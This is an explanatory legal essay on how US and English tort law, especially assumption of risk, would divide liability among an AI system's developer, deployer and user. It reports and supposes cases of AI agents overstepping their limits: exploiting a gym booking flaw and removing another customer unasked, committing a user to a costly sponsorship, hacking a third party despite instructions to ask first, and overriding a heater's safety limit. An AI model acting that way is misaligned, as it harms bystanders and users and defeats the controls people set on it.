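# Who pays when a user tells an AI system to do something risky: dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

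## The parties, the kinds of instruction and the kinds of victim

When an instruction to an AI system leads to someone suffering a loss, three parties may have to pay: the company that built the system, the business that deployed it, and the user who gave the instruction. In the United States, liability is divided among them mostly under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Courts developed these rules for drivers, landowners, employers and manufacturers, and have only begun to apply them to software that takes actions of its own.

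In an Australian case reported in August 2026, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a popular gym class. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found a weakness in the gym's booking system that let it reserve places well before booking normally opened. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the first customer on the list, apparently while testing whether the system would allow it, and reported that he was now third. He told it to reverse the change, but it could not. Sharma (2026) points out in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that he had never asked the agent to remove anybody.

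A place on a waiting list is too small a loss to justify a lawsuit, but it raises the same question of who is liable as a larger loss would. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* used the episode to introduce that question and listed four parties that might be liable: the model maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who set the task.

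### Developer, deployer and user

An AI model is the trained component that predicts, generates or decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI system" to mean one or more models combined with other parts, such as an interface or content filters, to make something a person can use. An AI agent is a system that can use tools and act on its surroundings, for example by browsing, sending messages, buying things or switching on devices, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it in roughly this way.

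The developer is the company that builds and releases the model or system. The deployer is the business that configures an AI system and offers it to others, or runs it in its own operations. The user gives the instruction. A third party is anyone harmed who neither used the system nor agreed to its use.

Real supply chains involve more than three kinds of actor. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the discussions of a working group of Singaporean lawyers, officials and company representatives. The group counted seven kinds, including the firms that supply the tools an agent calls on and the platforms on which other firms build agents. Three roles are still enough for most disputes, because they identify who could have done something about the danger. The developer chooses the training data and the built-in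 safeguards but sees little of how people will use the model. The deployer knows more about the use, and decides which devices and accounts the agent can reach and when it must stop and ask. The user writes the instruction and can watch, approve or interrupt, but cannot change how the underlying model behaves.

One company can fill two roles. A developer that sells its own assistant directly to the public is also the deployer, and a shop that sets up an agent to reorder its stock is both deployer and user. The roles can also overlap for individuals. In the gym case, Anthropic developed the model, Claude, and the man ran it through an agent platform called OpenClaw. To the extent that he chose the agent's permissions himself, he was doing part of a deployer's work. The Singapore group faced the same question with an imaginary consumer, Alice, who sets her agent's goals and limits. It briefly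 considered calling her a deployer but kept her as a user.

Whether a party is labelled a developer, deployer or user matters because statutes attach duties to these labels, and they do not all define them the same way. Under the EU's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system for professional purposes is a "deployer", while someone using it for private purposes is not. Bengio and colleagues count as a developer any organisation that designs, builds *or adapts* a model or system, which would include many businesses that other schemes call deployers. The experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) worked with a definition of the user as someone who uses or relies on an AI system "without significant modification", so a customer who significantly modifies the product may no longer be only a user.

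### Who suffered the loss

The victim in the gym case was a stranger, but often it is the user. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* story about a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The man said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

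If that man sued the agent's maker, the defence would first point to his own instruction. He chose to use the agent, chose the words and went to bed. The strongest version of this argument is assumption of risk, a defence that defeats or reduces the claim of an injured person who knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger. The customer who lost a place at the gym did not accept any danger, and a user who accepts a risk to his own property cannot accept one on someone else's behalf.

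A deployer's terms of use may make the user responsible for everything the agent does, but under the doctrine of privity a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it. The deployer can therefore rely on those terms against the user, but not against a stranger who never saw them.

The user's legal position depends on who is suing. When he sues for his own loss, a reckless order reduces what he recovers. When the stranger sues, the user is a possible defendant alongside the companies, and the same order is evidence that he was careless towards the stranger, which may increase what he owes. The order does not by itself reduce what the companies owe the stranger, although they may argue that the user's conduct was the real cause of the harm.

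Strangers also differ in whether they could have prevented the loss. The gym's customer could not. The gym, however, ran a booking system that, according to the agent, did not check who was cancelling whose reservation, and a defendant would raise that if the gym claimed for its own losses. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault by the injured person defeats the whole claim. The Singapore group left open how far a business should now guard against other people's agents, for instance with tests that block automated visitors, and thought the answer might change as agents become more common. This defence would rest on the gym's own carelessness, not on any consent to the user's order.

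### What the instruction said

In an act instruction, the user names the harmful step, such as "cancel the first booking on the list". In a goal instruction, the user names only the result, such as "get me into the class", and leaves the system to choose the steps. Yao describes this split as the human controlling the "what" and the agent controlling the "how". The agent then breaks the instruction into smaller tasks, picks tools, checks the results and revises its plan, possibly many times, and the harmful step may occur at any point.

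The distinction matters because it bears on what the user knew. A user who names a step knows that it will happen, though he may not know that it is dangerous, while a user who names only the goal may know neither. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which examines negligence claims against users, notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions its user could not foresee, but that setting a task may entail the steps the task requires. If the user knows there is only one way to reach the goal, a goal instruction is effectively an act instruction.

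Many real orders fall in between. A user who says "Move me up the waiting list" is asking for something at other people's expense, because moving up out of turn means passing someone, but is not asking the agent to remove anyone. A court could reasonably find that the man at the gym asked for a small unfairness and got a different and worse one.

A goal instruction can also carry limits. Three months before the Australian reports, the Singapore group published a hypothetical in which Alice tells her agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight, and to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. The document holding her details is offline, so the agent hacks the company that hosts it, causing further disruption there and exposing strangers' personal data. Its written reasoning shows that it classed the hack as high-impact and would have consulted her, but she was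 asleep and the class might fill up. Alice's instructions are hard to count against her because the agent disobeyed them.

The remaining kind of instruction is a confirmation after a specific warning. The agent stops, names the danger and asks whether to continue, and the user says yes. Even if he began by giving the agent only a goal, he now knows both the step and the risk, provided he read and understood the message. A line in the terms of use saying that agents "may sometimes take unexpected actions" is much weaker evidence of that knowledge, because it doesn't name a particular danger or appear when the user has to decide. In autonomous mode, the user lets the agent act without asking for confirmation, so this exchange doesn't take place.

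### The workshop fire

One invented example will test the rules. A man uses a home-control agent to get his workshop warm by morning. A deployer sells the agent, which runs on a developer's model. The agent overrides the heater's temperature limit, and the workshop catches fire. The fire does $40,000 of damage to the man's property and $100,000 to his neighbour's. In a real case, the heater's manufacturer might also be a defendant, but the example leaves it out.

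The amounts and the parties stay fixed. Only the conversation changes.

| Version | What passed between the man and the agent | Kind of instruction | What he knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | He ordered the agent to override the limit | Act instruction | The step, and perhaps the danger |
| B | He said only "keep it at 25 degrees whatever it takes" | Goal instruction | Neither, unless other evidence shows it |
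| C | The agent warned of fire and he confirmed | Confirmation after a specific warning | The step and the danger |

Version B is the most open to argument. A company's lawyer would say that "whatever it takes" gave permission for everything, including the override. The man would answer that people who say this about heating mean that they don't mind the electricity bill. Much could depend on whether he knew that the heater could not hold 25 degrees within its limit, which is a fact outside the conversation.

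Every version involves two losses. The man can bring his $40,000 claim only against the companies, while the neighbour can bring a $100,000 claim against the companies and the man.

### The claims they could bring

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and a claimant has to prove four things. In a claim against the deployer, the neighbour must first prove duty, meaning that the deployer owed some care to people in the neighbour's position. The second is breach, meaning that a reasonable deployer would have done better, perhaps by preventing the agent from changing the temperature limit. The third is causation, meaning that the breach led to the fire. The fourth is damage the law will compensate, here the $100,000.

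The Singapore group had trouble finding a duty of care in Alice's case, because a provider that owes care to everyone its agent might affect almost owes it to the whole world. A duty to the neighbour is easier to establish. American courts are generally readier to find a duty where someone's conduct created a risk of physical harm, and a hazard in a heated workshop would obviously threaten the house next door.

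Negligence claims are also limited by foreseeability, meaning what a reasonable person would have anticipated. The Singapore group separated the risk of harm, the type of harm and the manner in which it came about, and noted that the law generally does not require anyone to foresee the manner. Fire is a very foreseeable type of harm from an overheated heater, so a defendant would not normally escape liability because the fire resulted from an agent's unusual reading of "whatever it takes".

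The same four elements apply to the man when his neighbour sues him. For a general-purpose agent sold to the public, the Singapore group suggested judging the user against a "reasonable non-technical user", and doubted that such a person must watch the agent constantly. That seems right for version B, where sitting up all night beside the heater would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but it does little to help the man's defence in version C.

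Under product liability, those who make or sell a defective product are responsible for the injuries it causes. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design, such as a home-control agent that cannot change safety limits, would have avoided the harm. Failure to warn means the product lacked adequate instructions or warnings about a danger its users would not otherwise understand. Lawyers often call product liability strict, but American courts frequently ask whether the design or warning was reasonable, which brings it close to negligence.

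Strict liability proper does not require proof of carelessness. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without any finding of negligence. Some members of the Singapore group thought this kind of escape was a helpful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of classing agents as dangerous things. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

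Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, as an employer is liable for an employee's. It fits AI agents awkwardly because they are not legal persons and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

The other terms concern defences and the division of the bill:

- Assumption of risk can be express (a contractual release), primary (a finding that the defendant owed or breached no duty) or secondary (a knowing encounter with a danger the defendant negligently created).
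- Comparative fault divides a loss by each party's percentage of responsibility, and in most of the United States it has replaced contributory negligence.
- Under joint and several liability the neighbour could collect the whole $100,000 from any one liable party, who must then recover the others' shares from them.
- Under several liability each liable party pays only its own percentage, so the neighbour bears the loss if one of them has no money.
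- Foreseeable misuse is a wrong or unintended use that the maker should have expected and designed or warned against.
- A superseding cause is a later act so unexpected or independent that it ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability; *Operational Agency* (2026) allows that a user's malicious prompt could be one, but not a user's failure to step in when the developer's design kept him from seeing what the agent was doing.

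The main evidence for whether the fire belongs to version A, B or C would be the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, warnings, approvals and actions in the session. Yao proposes that courts use the log to find where the agent departed from the task the user had authorised. The log is better evidence of what the man typed and what the agent did than of why the agent did it, because a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached a decision. The neighbour has no copy and would have to get one from the man or the deployer.

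## How assumption of risk grew and shrank

Suppose the man in version C of the workshop fire sues the deployer for his $40,000 loss. According to the log, the agent warned him of the risk of fire and he told it to carry on. In 1900 an American court might well have dismissed his claim for that reason alone. Today most American courts would let a jury weigh his decision against any carelessness by the deployer, and he could still recover part of his loss.

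In *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, Kenneth Simons (2002) divides the history of the defence into three stages. Nineteenth-century judges applied it broadly, mostly against injured workers. Later judges limited it to people who had a real choice and knew of the specific danger. Then, as states replaced contributory negligence with comparative fault, most courts stopped treating assumption of risk as a separate defence to negligence. Simons admits that these stages are a simplification. New Jersey's highest court, for example, merged the defence into contributory negligence while contributory negligence still barred a claim completely.

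### Workers who stayed on the job

Older cases often state the defence in Latin as *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "a willing person suffers no legal wrong". American courts first relied on the idea in claims by workers against their employers. The plaintiff in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842) drove trains for two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist. In October 1837 his engine ran off the track at a switch that another employee had allegedly left in the wrong position, and a wheel crushed his right hand.

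If the same mistake had hurt a passer-by, the railroad would have had to pay, because employers were already liable for their employees' carelessness towards strangers. Lemuel Shaw, the chief justice of Massachusetts, refused to give a fellow employee the same right. He reasoned that someone who takes a job for pay accepts its ordinary dangers, including careless colleagues, and that the law presumes the wages reflect those dangers. Shaw also thought the rule would make workers safer, since they could watch one another, report misconduct and leave if the employer did nothing.

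Farwell's side replied that a worker in one department cannot watch a worker in another, perhaps miles away. Shaw answered that courts could never draw a workable line between departments, and that the rule depended on an implied contract, not on the worker's ability to protect himself. This contract was largely a fiction, because nobody had shown that Farwell and the railroad ever discussed who would bear the cost of a misplaced switch. Simons points out that the court also did not require proof that Farwell knew or should have known of the danger.

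Shaw based the worker's acceptance of risk on the employment contract, so the employer's liability to strangers, who had no such contract, did not change. The neighbour in the workshop fire is in the same position as those strangers.

The worker in *Lamson v. American Axe & Tool Co* (1900) clearly knew the risk. Lamson painted hatchets and hung them to dry on a rack in front of him. About a year before the accident, the company put in new racks, and the hatchets were liable to fall off when nearby machinery shook the pegs. He complained to the superintendent, who told him in substance to use the racks or leave. He kept working, and a hatchet fell on him.

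The Massachusetts court was willing to assume that the racks were dangerous and improper, but Lamson still lost. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then the state's chief justice, wrote that Lamson had understood the danger better than anyone and that "He stayed and took the risk." This was true even though he stayed partly because he feared losing his job. Lamson's complaint was good evidence that both he and the company knew about the racks.

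Some courts went further and barred claims by workers who had not noticed a danger but should have. Later judges softened this rule a little by letting a worker rely for a reasonable time on the employer's promise to fix the problem.

Legislatures then removed the defence from most workplaces. Under workers' compensation statutes, an employer pays for a range of injuries at work without proof of fault, and cannot argue that the worker accepted the danger. Simons notes that these statutes replaced tort law partly because the defence was harsh. In New Jersey, employers and workers could choose to keep the ordinary right to sue, but the statute still barred the employer from arguing that the worker had assumed the risk of unsafe premises or equipment. An employee hurt at work by his employer's AI agent would therefore usually claim compensation without any argument about consent, though he might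 still sue the outside company that built the agent.

### The Flopper

By then the defence had spread well beyond the workplace. *Assuming the Risk* (Feldman and Stein, 2010) traces this through the textbooks. Francis Hilliard's 1859 treatise, the first American book on torts, applied the idea to servants who stayed in a job they knew to be dangerous. By 1895 Charles Warren was presenting it as a part of general negligence law that did not require an employer and a servant.

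The best-known case outside the workplace is *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929). The Flopper, a ride at Coney Island in New York, was a moving belt that ran up a slope between padded walls. Riders tried to sit or stand on it, and many fell, which was the purpose of the ride. James Murphy stepped on, felt a jerk, fell and fractured a kneecap. He claimed that the belt stopped and started violently, ran too fast and had no railing. A jury found for him, but New York's highest court reversed the judgment by six votes to one and ordered a new trial.

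Benjamin Cardozo, the chief judge, thought the jerk added little to the case even if Murphy could prove it. The danger was a fall, and Murphy had watched other people fall before he got on. "The timorous may stay at home," Cardozo wrote. He compared Murphy to a fencer who accepts the chance of a thrust, or a spectator who accepts the chance of being hit by a baseball.

Cardozo limited this acceptance to dangers that were obvious and necessary to the ride. He would have seen the case differently if the danger had been hidden, or so serious that riders would naturally assume someone had guarded against it. Many accidents over time could also have shown that the ride was too dangerous to run without changes. The company estimated that 250,000 people a year visited the Flopper, and a nurse at the park's emergency hospital remembered earlier injuries but no broken bones.

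Murphy also testified that he had landed on bare wood. Cardozo accepted that missing padding would be a defect, "and one not obvious or known". Agreeing to the risk of a fall would not have covered that defect, but Murphy's lawyers had not put the case to the jury on that basis. The ride may also have been rougher than the opinion suggests. Simons later found that the belt was only sixteen inches wide, moved at nearly seven miles an hour and ran at least six feet from the walls on either side.

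The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out this narrower defence in its first two Restatements of Torts, in parts published in 1934 and 1965. A Restatement summarises the common law and has no legal force of its own, but courts often adopt its rules. Under both of these Restatements, the defendant had to show that the plaintiff actually knew of the specific danger and voluntarily faced it.

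California's courts applied the knowledge requirement strictly. In *Vierra v. Fifth Avenue Rental Service* (1963), a flying piece of metal hit a man in the eye near some drilling, and the state's supreme court held that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on assumption of risk. The defendant had to prove that the man himself knew of the particular danger and how great it was. A user's general awareness that AI agents make mistakes would not meet that standard.

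The second Restatement also treated a choice as involuntary if the defendant's wrongdoing left the plaintiff no other reasonable way to avoid harm or exercise a right. Courts that still recognise the defence would now probably say that Lamson had no real choice. This change would help the man in version C less, because refusing the agent's request would have left him with a cold workshop, while Lamson would have lost his job.

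Rescuers were a harder problem. Suppose a landlord carelessly lets a building become a fire hazard, and a tenant runs into the flames to save his child. He knows the danger and chooses to face it, yet few people would deny him compensation. The Restatement called a reasonable rescue involuntary. Simons considers this intellectually dishonest, because the tenant plainly made a choice, and it's hard to see why the same choice would become voluntary if the rescue were unreasonable. Judges who let such a tenant recover were really asking whether he had behaved reasonably.

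### Merger into comparative fault

New Jersey's highest court made that question explicit in *Meistrich v. Casino Arena Attractions, Inc.* (1959). Sidney Meistrich fell at a skating rink. There was evidence that the staff's unusual preparation of the ice had left it too hard, and so too slippery, for an average skater. Meistrich had noticed his skates slipping on the turns but stayed on the ice, skating cross-handed with someone else. The jury found for the rink after a muddled instruction on assumption of risk, and the higher courts set the verdict aside.

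The court explained that judges had been using "assumption of risk" for two ideas, the primary and secondary forms, and that the old workplace cases had confused them. Under the primary form, an employer who ran a reasonably safe factory was not liable for the dangers that remained, because he had not been negligent. The secondary form let an employer who had negligently run an unsafe factory escape liability if the worker knew about the danger and stayed.

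The court held that secondary assumption of risk was just a kind of contributory negligence. A jury should ask whether a reasonably careful person would have taken the known risk and, if so, would have acted as the plaintiff did while taking it. A man who runs into a burning building may pass this test if he is rescuing a child and fail it if he is fetching his hat.

In 1959 contributory negligence still barred a plaintiff's whole claim in New Jersey, so the ruling helped only plaintiffs who had acted reasonably. If a jury decided Meistrich had been careless to stay on the ice, he would get nothing.

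California removed the complete bar in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). Nga Li had turned left across three lanes towards a service station, in front of a taxi driving too fast through the junction on a yellow light. The trial judge found both drivers negligent and, under the existing rule, awarded her nothing. The California Supreme Court called this all-or-nothing rule unfair and divided losses by fault instead, so that even a plaintiff who was mostly to blame could recover something. Twenty-five other states had already passed statutes dividing losses by fault, and Florida's supreme court had made the change itself. Three years later the California Supreme Court extended this approach to strict liability for defective products.

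*Li* also merged assumption of risk into the new system where it was "no more than a variant of contributory negligence". Lower courts disagreed about how much of the defence survived. Some thought that only unreasonable risk-taking had merged, so a plaintiff who reasonably accepted a known danger still recovered nothing, while one who accepted it unreasonably recovered part of his loss. These courts recognised that the result was odd but believed that the *Li* court had intended it.

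The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Knight v. Jewett* (1992). At a Super Bowl party in 1987, some guests played touch football on a dirt lot during half-time. Michael Jewett ran into Kendra Knight, who told him not to play so rough or she would have to stop. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand. Surgeons amputated her little finger after three operations failed.

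If the case had depended on consent, Knight's protest would have been strong evidence for her. The lead opinion made it irrelevant, holding that the court should decide whether Jewett owed her a duty to avoid what he did, based on the activity and the parties' relationship to it. It concluded that a player in such a game is liable to another player for intentional or reckless injury but not for ordinary carelessness, and Knight lost. When a defendant breaches a duty, however, a plaintiff's decision to face the known danger counts in comparing the parties' fault. Only three justices signed the opinion, but a fourth agreed on these general rules.

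Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, would have kept consent as the basis of the defence. The lead opinion rejected this because every driver knows other drivers may be careless, yet nobody thinks that driving means giving up the right to compensation. Another objection was that a consent test would make liability depend on what each plaintiff privately knew, even when the defendants had behaved identically. Under the duty test, a novice skier who has never heard of moguls (the bumps on a ski run) cannot recover for falling over one, because bumps are part of skiing, but a skier who knows that the resort neglects its towropes can recover if one fails.

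In a later case about a swimmer whose coach allegedly insisted that she dive despite her fear, the court explained that the limited duty exists so that the threat of lawsuits doesn't discourage people from playing sport vigorously. According to the legal blog Appellate Strategist, the court voted six to one in *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012) to extend the rule beyond sport to an amusement park's bumper cars.

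*Knight* began from the general rule that people must take care not to injure others, and it treated sport as special because the dangers are often part of what the players want. Someone who uses an AI agent to heat a workshop does not want the danger, so the case gives little support to a company that might argue that occasional mistakes are an inherent risk of using its agents.

In 2000 the American Law Institute adopted the merger in its Restatement (Third) on apportionment of liability, which rejects the separate defence. The plaintiff's knowledge can still matter, because knowingly running an unreasonable risk may increase his share of the fault.

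### Four categories, and why the label matters

Simons sorts the possible results into four categories. "Reasonable" and "unreasonable" in the table describe the plaintiff's own conduct.

| Category | Situation | A reasonable plaintiff recovers | An unreasonable plaintiff recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | The plaintiff validly agreed by contract not to hold the defendant liable | Nothing | Nothing |
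| Primary | The defendant owed no duty, or did not breach it | Nothing | Nothing |
| No assumption of risk | The defendant was negligent, and the plaintiff did not knowingly and voluntarily face the danger | Everything | Part |
| Secondary | The defendant was negligent, and the plaintiff knowingly and voluntarily faced the danger | Traditional rule: nothing. After merger: everything | Traditional rule: nothing. After merger: part |

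The Flopper can illustrate every row. If Murphy had signed a valid release before riding, his claim would belong in the express row. If he fell, as riders were supposed to, and the park had run the ride properly, his claim would belong in the primary row. If the padding was missing and he didn't know, he assumed no risk, and only his own carelessness could reduce the award. For the secondary row, Simons imagines a "Superflopper" that malfunctions and runs at twice its intended speed. A customer sees how fast it is going and steps on anyway.

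Express assumption of risk is the strongest form of the defense, because a release can cover dangers the plaintiff never thought about. Amy Stein reports in *Assuming the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that at least forty-six states allow such releases, but that courts often refuse to enforce them where the plaintiff had little bargaining power or the defendant was grossly negligent.

The actual *Murphy* decision fits two rows. Cardozo wrote about a man who saw the danger and took his chance, which sounds like secondary assumption of risk. But he found little evidence that anything was wrong with the ride, which puts the case in the primary row. Cardozo didn't need to choose in 1929, because Murphy lost either way. After merger, Murphy would still get nothing in the primary row, but in the secondary row he would get part of his damages, or all of them if it was reasonable to ride.

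The label also affects who decides the case and who bears the burden of proof. The judge decides whether the defendant owed any duty, which is a question of law, and can end the case before trial. The jury normally decides whether the defendant breached a duty and whether the plaintiff knowingly accepted a danger. The plaintiff has to prove duty and breach, but the defendant has to prove secondary assumption of risk. According to the lead opinion in *Knight*, one advantage of the duty approach is that judges can dispose of more cases without a trial.

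In version C, the deployer's best result would be a ruling that it had no duty to protect a user from a danger he had specifically approved. If the court refused, the deployer could argue to the jury that reasonable care required only a clear warning. The man would answer that a careful deployer would not let an agent override a fire-safety limit, whatever the user replied. If the jury agreed with him, his confirmation could only reduce the award.

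Merger has not entirely settled the results. The lead opinion in *Knight* let a jury consider a plaintiff's choice of an unusually risky sport even if the choice was reasonable, so a reasonable risk-taker in California may not recover full damages. When Simons wrote in 2002, courts in several states, including Georgia, Nebraska and Rhode Island, still recognised the traditional defence.

Statutes elsewhere have preserved the defence for some activities. New Jersey Courts' *Assumption of Risk* (2001), a note for trial judges revised in 2023, says the defence is no longer valid in ordinary negligence cases but lists statutory exceptions for skiing, roller skating and horse riding. Feldman and Stein describe how ski resorts and their insurers lobbied state legislatures for this kind of protection. Comparing three skiing states, they found that resorts did better in California, which had no such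 statute, than in Vermont and Colorado, which did. They warn that their data is imperfect, but it suggests that judges' views about duty can matter as much to an industry as a statute written for it.

### Whether consent still does any work

Many scholars would like to get rid of the phrase. Fleming James argued in 1968 that, apart from express agreements, assumption of risk "deserves no separate existence". On this view, a claim fails without any defence if the defendant owed no duty, and the law already has a rule for careless plaintiffs.

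Sugarman (1997), in *Assumption of Risk*, distinguishes accepting a physical danger from accepting its cost. He imagines a plastic surgeon who tells a patient that she might operate carelessly and leave his face distorted. The patient says, "I'll take that chance," and she does operate carelessly. He knowingly took the risk, but he can still sue because agreeing to the operation didn't mean agreeing to pay for her negligence.

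Sugarman thinks Murphy lost for a simpler reason: the amusement park had done nothing wrong. He notes that a five-year-old at a baseball game who knows nothing about foul balls loses her claim just as an experienced fan does, so knowledge cannot be the explanation. The stadium wins because it is reasonable to leave most seats unscreened. Sugarman also argues that a warning is not always enough, because sometimes the defendant has to make the thing safer. The man in version C would say the same about the heater.

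Simons agrees that the traditional defence was far too broad, but he doesn't think reasonableness can completely replace consent. Running the Flopper was acceptable partly because everyone on it wanted to be there. It would be negligent to install the same belt as the only way out of a railway station. Sugarman comes close to accepting this when he says that boxers' agreement to fight is what makes the punches legitimate.

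Simons also compares negligence with intentional wrongs. A person who consents to being hit cannot sue for battery, however foolish the consent was. If foolish consent defeats a claim against someone who meant to hit the plaintiff, it is strange that consent does not by itself defeat a claim against someone who was merely careless. He would keep the defence in two narrow situations, where the plaintiff actually preferred the dangerous option or pressed for a dealing that the defendant could have refused.

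Sugarman's account seems better for most accidents. People run known risks all day without agreeing to bear the cost of other people's negligence, and a user who clicks past a warning may be doing the same. Simons's argument is stronger when the plaintiff asked for the danger. One of his examples is a passenger who urges a driver to speed, and a user who orders an agent to override a safety limit, as in version A, looks much like that passenger.

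### Volenti in English law

English courts still treat *volenti* as a complete defence, but they rarely apply it. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), nine years before Lamson lost his case, the House of Lords found for a man who was drilling rock while a crane swung stones over his head. He knew about the danger and kept working, but the judges held that this did not mean he had agreed to run the risk. Since 1945 a statute has let English courts reduce a careless claimant's damages instead of refusing them, so judges have had less reason to use the older defence.

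In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a case about a learner driver, Lord Denning held that a claimant who knew of a danger loses only if he also agreed, expressly or by implication, to give up any claim for negligence. This is close to Sugarman's distinction between accepting a danger and accepting its cost. Claimants do occasionally lose, as in *Morris v Murray* (1991), where a man spent an afternoon drinking with a friend and then flew with him in the friend's light aircraft, which crashed. The Court of Appeal held that he had accepted the risk and could not recover damages.

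British law also limits how far a company can rely on its terms of use. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a trader cannot use a contract term to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A consumer also does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to a term that tries to exclude or limit the trader's liability for negligence.

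## When a user's order counts as accepting the danger

In the workshop fire, the man's consent affects only his own claim for $40,000. In most American states, a careless order would only reduce his award. But he could recover nothing in the eleven jurisdictions where, by Stein's count, assumption of risk survives as a separate defence in all its forms. Elsewhere, a valid release or a ruling that the companies owed him no duty would also defeat his claim. A court therefore needs a way to tell when an order amounts to agreeing to bear the loss.

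### Wanting the dangerous option

Simons begins with the injured person's options. The traditional defence compares staying away with taking part and facing the danger that the defendant carelessly created. On that comparison, Meistrich accepted the risk, because he kept skating after noticing that the ice was too slippery. But the rink had a duty to provide a third option, properly prepared ice. He would very likely have chosen that, so his decision to keep skating showed only that he preferred bad ice to going home.

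Simons calls it "full preference" when someone wants the dangerous version more than the safe one. He imagines a skater from an extreme sports club who has been looking for unusually slippery ice, and a customer who sees the double-speed Flopper and says, "This looks like even more fun!" The passenger who urges a driver to speed is in the same position, because he does not want a careful driver. None of these people can fairly complain that the defendant failed to give them the safe version, even if their preference was not sensible.

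An order to an AI system can fit this description. Suppose a rider tells an assistant to remove the speed limit on his electric bike because he wants to go faster, and then crashes at a speed the limit would have prevented. The speed he asked for hurt him, and no safer method could have given him that speed. Most orders aren't like this. A user who wants a warm room gains nothing from a dangerous way of heating it, and would normally have accepted a safe one if the system had offered it.

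Even the rider might recover some damages. Simons discusses people who remove a machine's guard to make it easier to use. They fully prefer the risk, but he sees good arguments for awarding them part of their damages. A better design might have made the machine easy to use with the guard on, and courts in product cases are more willing to protect people from impulsive decisions, such as disabling a safety feature. He expects most states to allow a partial award if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen the removal. A company whose assistant removes speed limits on request could hardly deny that it foresaw their removal.

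The reporters who drafted the Third Restatement's rules on apportionment found the theory attractive but left it out, because no court had expressly relied on it and they worried that a narrow defence would gradually widen back into the broad one. Sugarman thinks the theory is unnecessary because ordinary rules of causation give the same answer. If a manufacturer carelessly fails to offer a hang glider with a safety cage, an expert who would have refused the cage anyway cannot say that the omission caused his injury.

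Simons replies by imagining two Flopper rides side by side, one at the proper speed and one at double speed. A thrill-seeker picks the fast one and falls. A careful park would have closed that ride, so the park's negligence did cause the fall, and only the man's preference for speed explains why he should lose his claim. The same reasoning applies to the electric bike if a careful company would never have let its assistant remove the limit.

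Courts would also have trouble determining what someone would have chosen had a safe option existed. That problem may be smaller with AI agents than with skating rinks, because if an agent offers a safer method and the user turns it down, the interaction log records the refusal. Simons calls it a close question whether courts should adopt full preference as a formal defence. He thinks the theory may be most useful for showing how much is wrong with the traditional defence.

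### Asking for help that the other could refuse

Simons's other category is "victim insistence on a relationship". A motorist's car breaks down on a deserted road in bad weather, and the only person who stops is drunk. The motorist knows this and asks for a lift anyway. He would much rather have a sober driver, so he doesn't fully prefer the risk. Accepting the lift may have been reasonable, in which case he would recover all his damages under comparative fault if the driver crashed. Simons thinks most people would find that result wrong.

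He also gives a variation on the skating rink example. The operator discovers that he has prepared the ice badly and announces that he will close until he can repair it. Some skaters urge him to stay open because they don't want to wait, and he agrees after warning them about the ice.

In each of these cases, the defendant could have refused without breaching any duty, and the victim made the request and got most of the benefit. Simons is less sure whether it also matters that the defendant could have kept the victim away from the danger. Freedom to refuse is not enough by itself. A doctor may be free to turn a patient away, but she cannot treat him on condition that he accepts careless treatment. Simons also says that if the rink would have had to refund the skaters when it closed, its financial interest in keeping them there would be a reason to hold it liable. One of his colleagues raised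 a similar doubt about a drunk cab driver, who is paid for the ride.

A company selling an AI agent looks more like the cab driver than the stranger who stops, because it has invited the public to give the agent orders, usually for a fee. The agent can refuse an order, but the company decided in advance which orders it should refuse, and the company loses customers if the agent refuses too often. A hobbyist who lends a neighbour a home-made agent for free, and explains its faults, would have a much better claim to this defence.

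A commercial company has its strongest argument that the user accepted the danger when the user argued the system out of a refusal. Suppose an agent refuses to disable a heater's limit because of the fire risk, the user promises to sit and watch, and the agent eventually complies. This is similar to the skaters changing the rink operator's mind. But the operator was dealing with one group of people on one afternoon, while a company knows that some of its many users will push and can decide beforehand how the agent should respond to all of them.

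It also matters who first suggested the dangerous step. Simons borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who called consent "strong" when a person makes the request and "weak" when he agrees to someone else's. A user who types an order to override a limit gives strong consent. If the agent proposes the override and he presses "yes", his consent is weak, even though he may know more about the danger by then.

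### What the user has to know

To use the defence, a company must prove both that the user chose to use the AI and that the user knew the specific danger. Stein expects knowledge to be harder to prove. People usually use AI voluntarily, most clearly when they buy a device for themselves, and early adopters are often keen to try it. If courts applied the knowledge requirement loosely, most early adopters would lose their claims, but if they applied it strictly, almost no AI company could use the defence.

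Electricity caused the same difficulty. In 1909 Montana's highest court held that a carpenter killed by an electric shock had not assumed the risk, because he was not an electrician and did not know that the work was unsafe. Ten years later North Carolina's highest court held that a man with more than a decade's experience with electric wires had assumed the risk.

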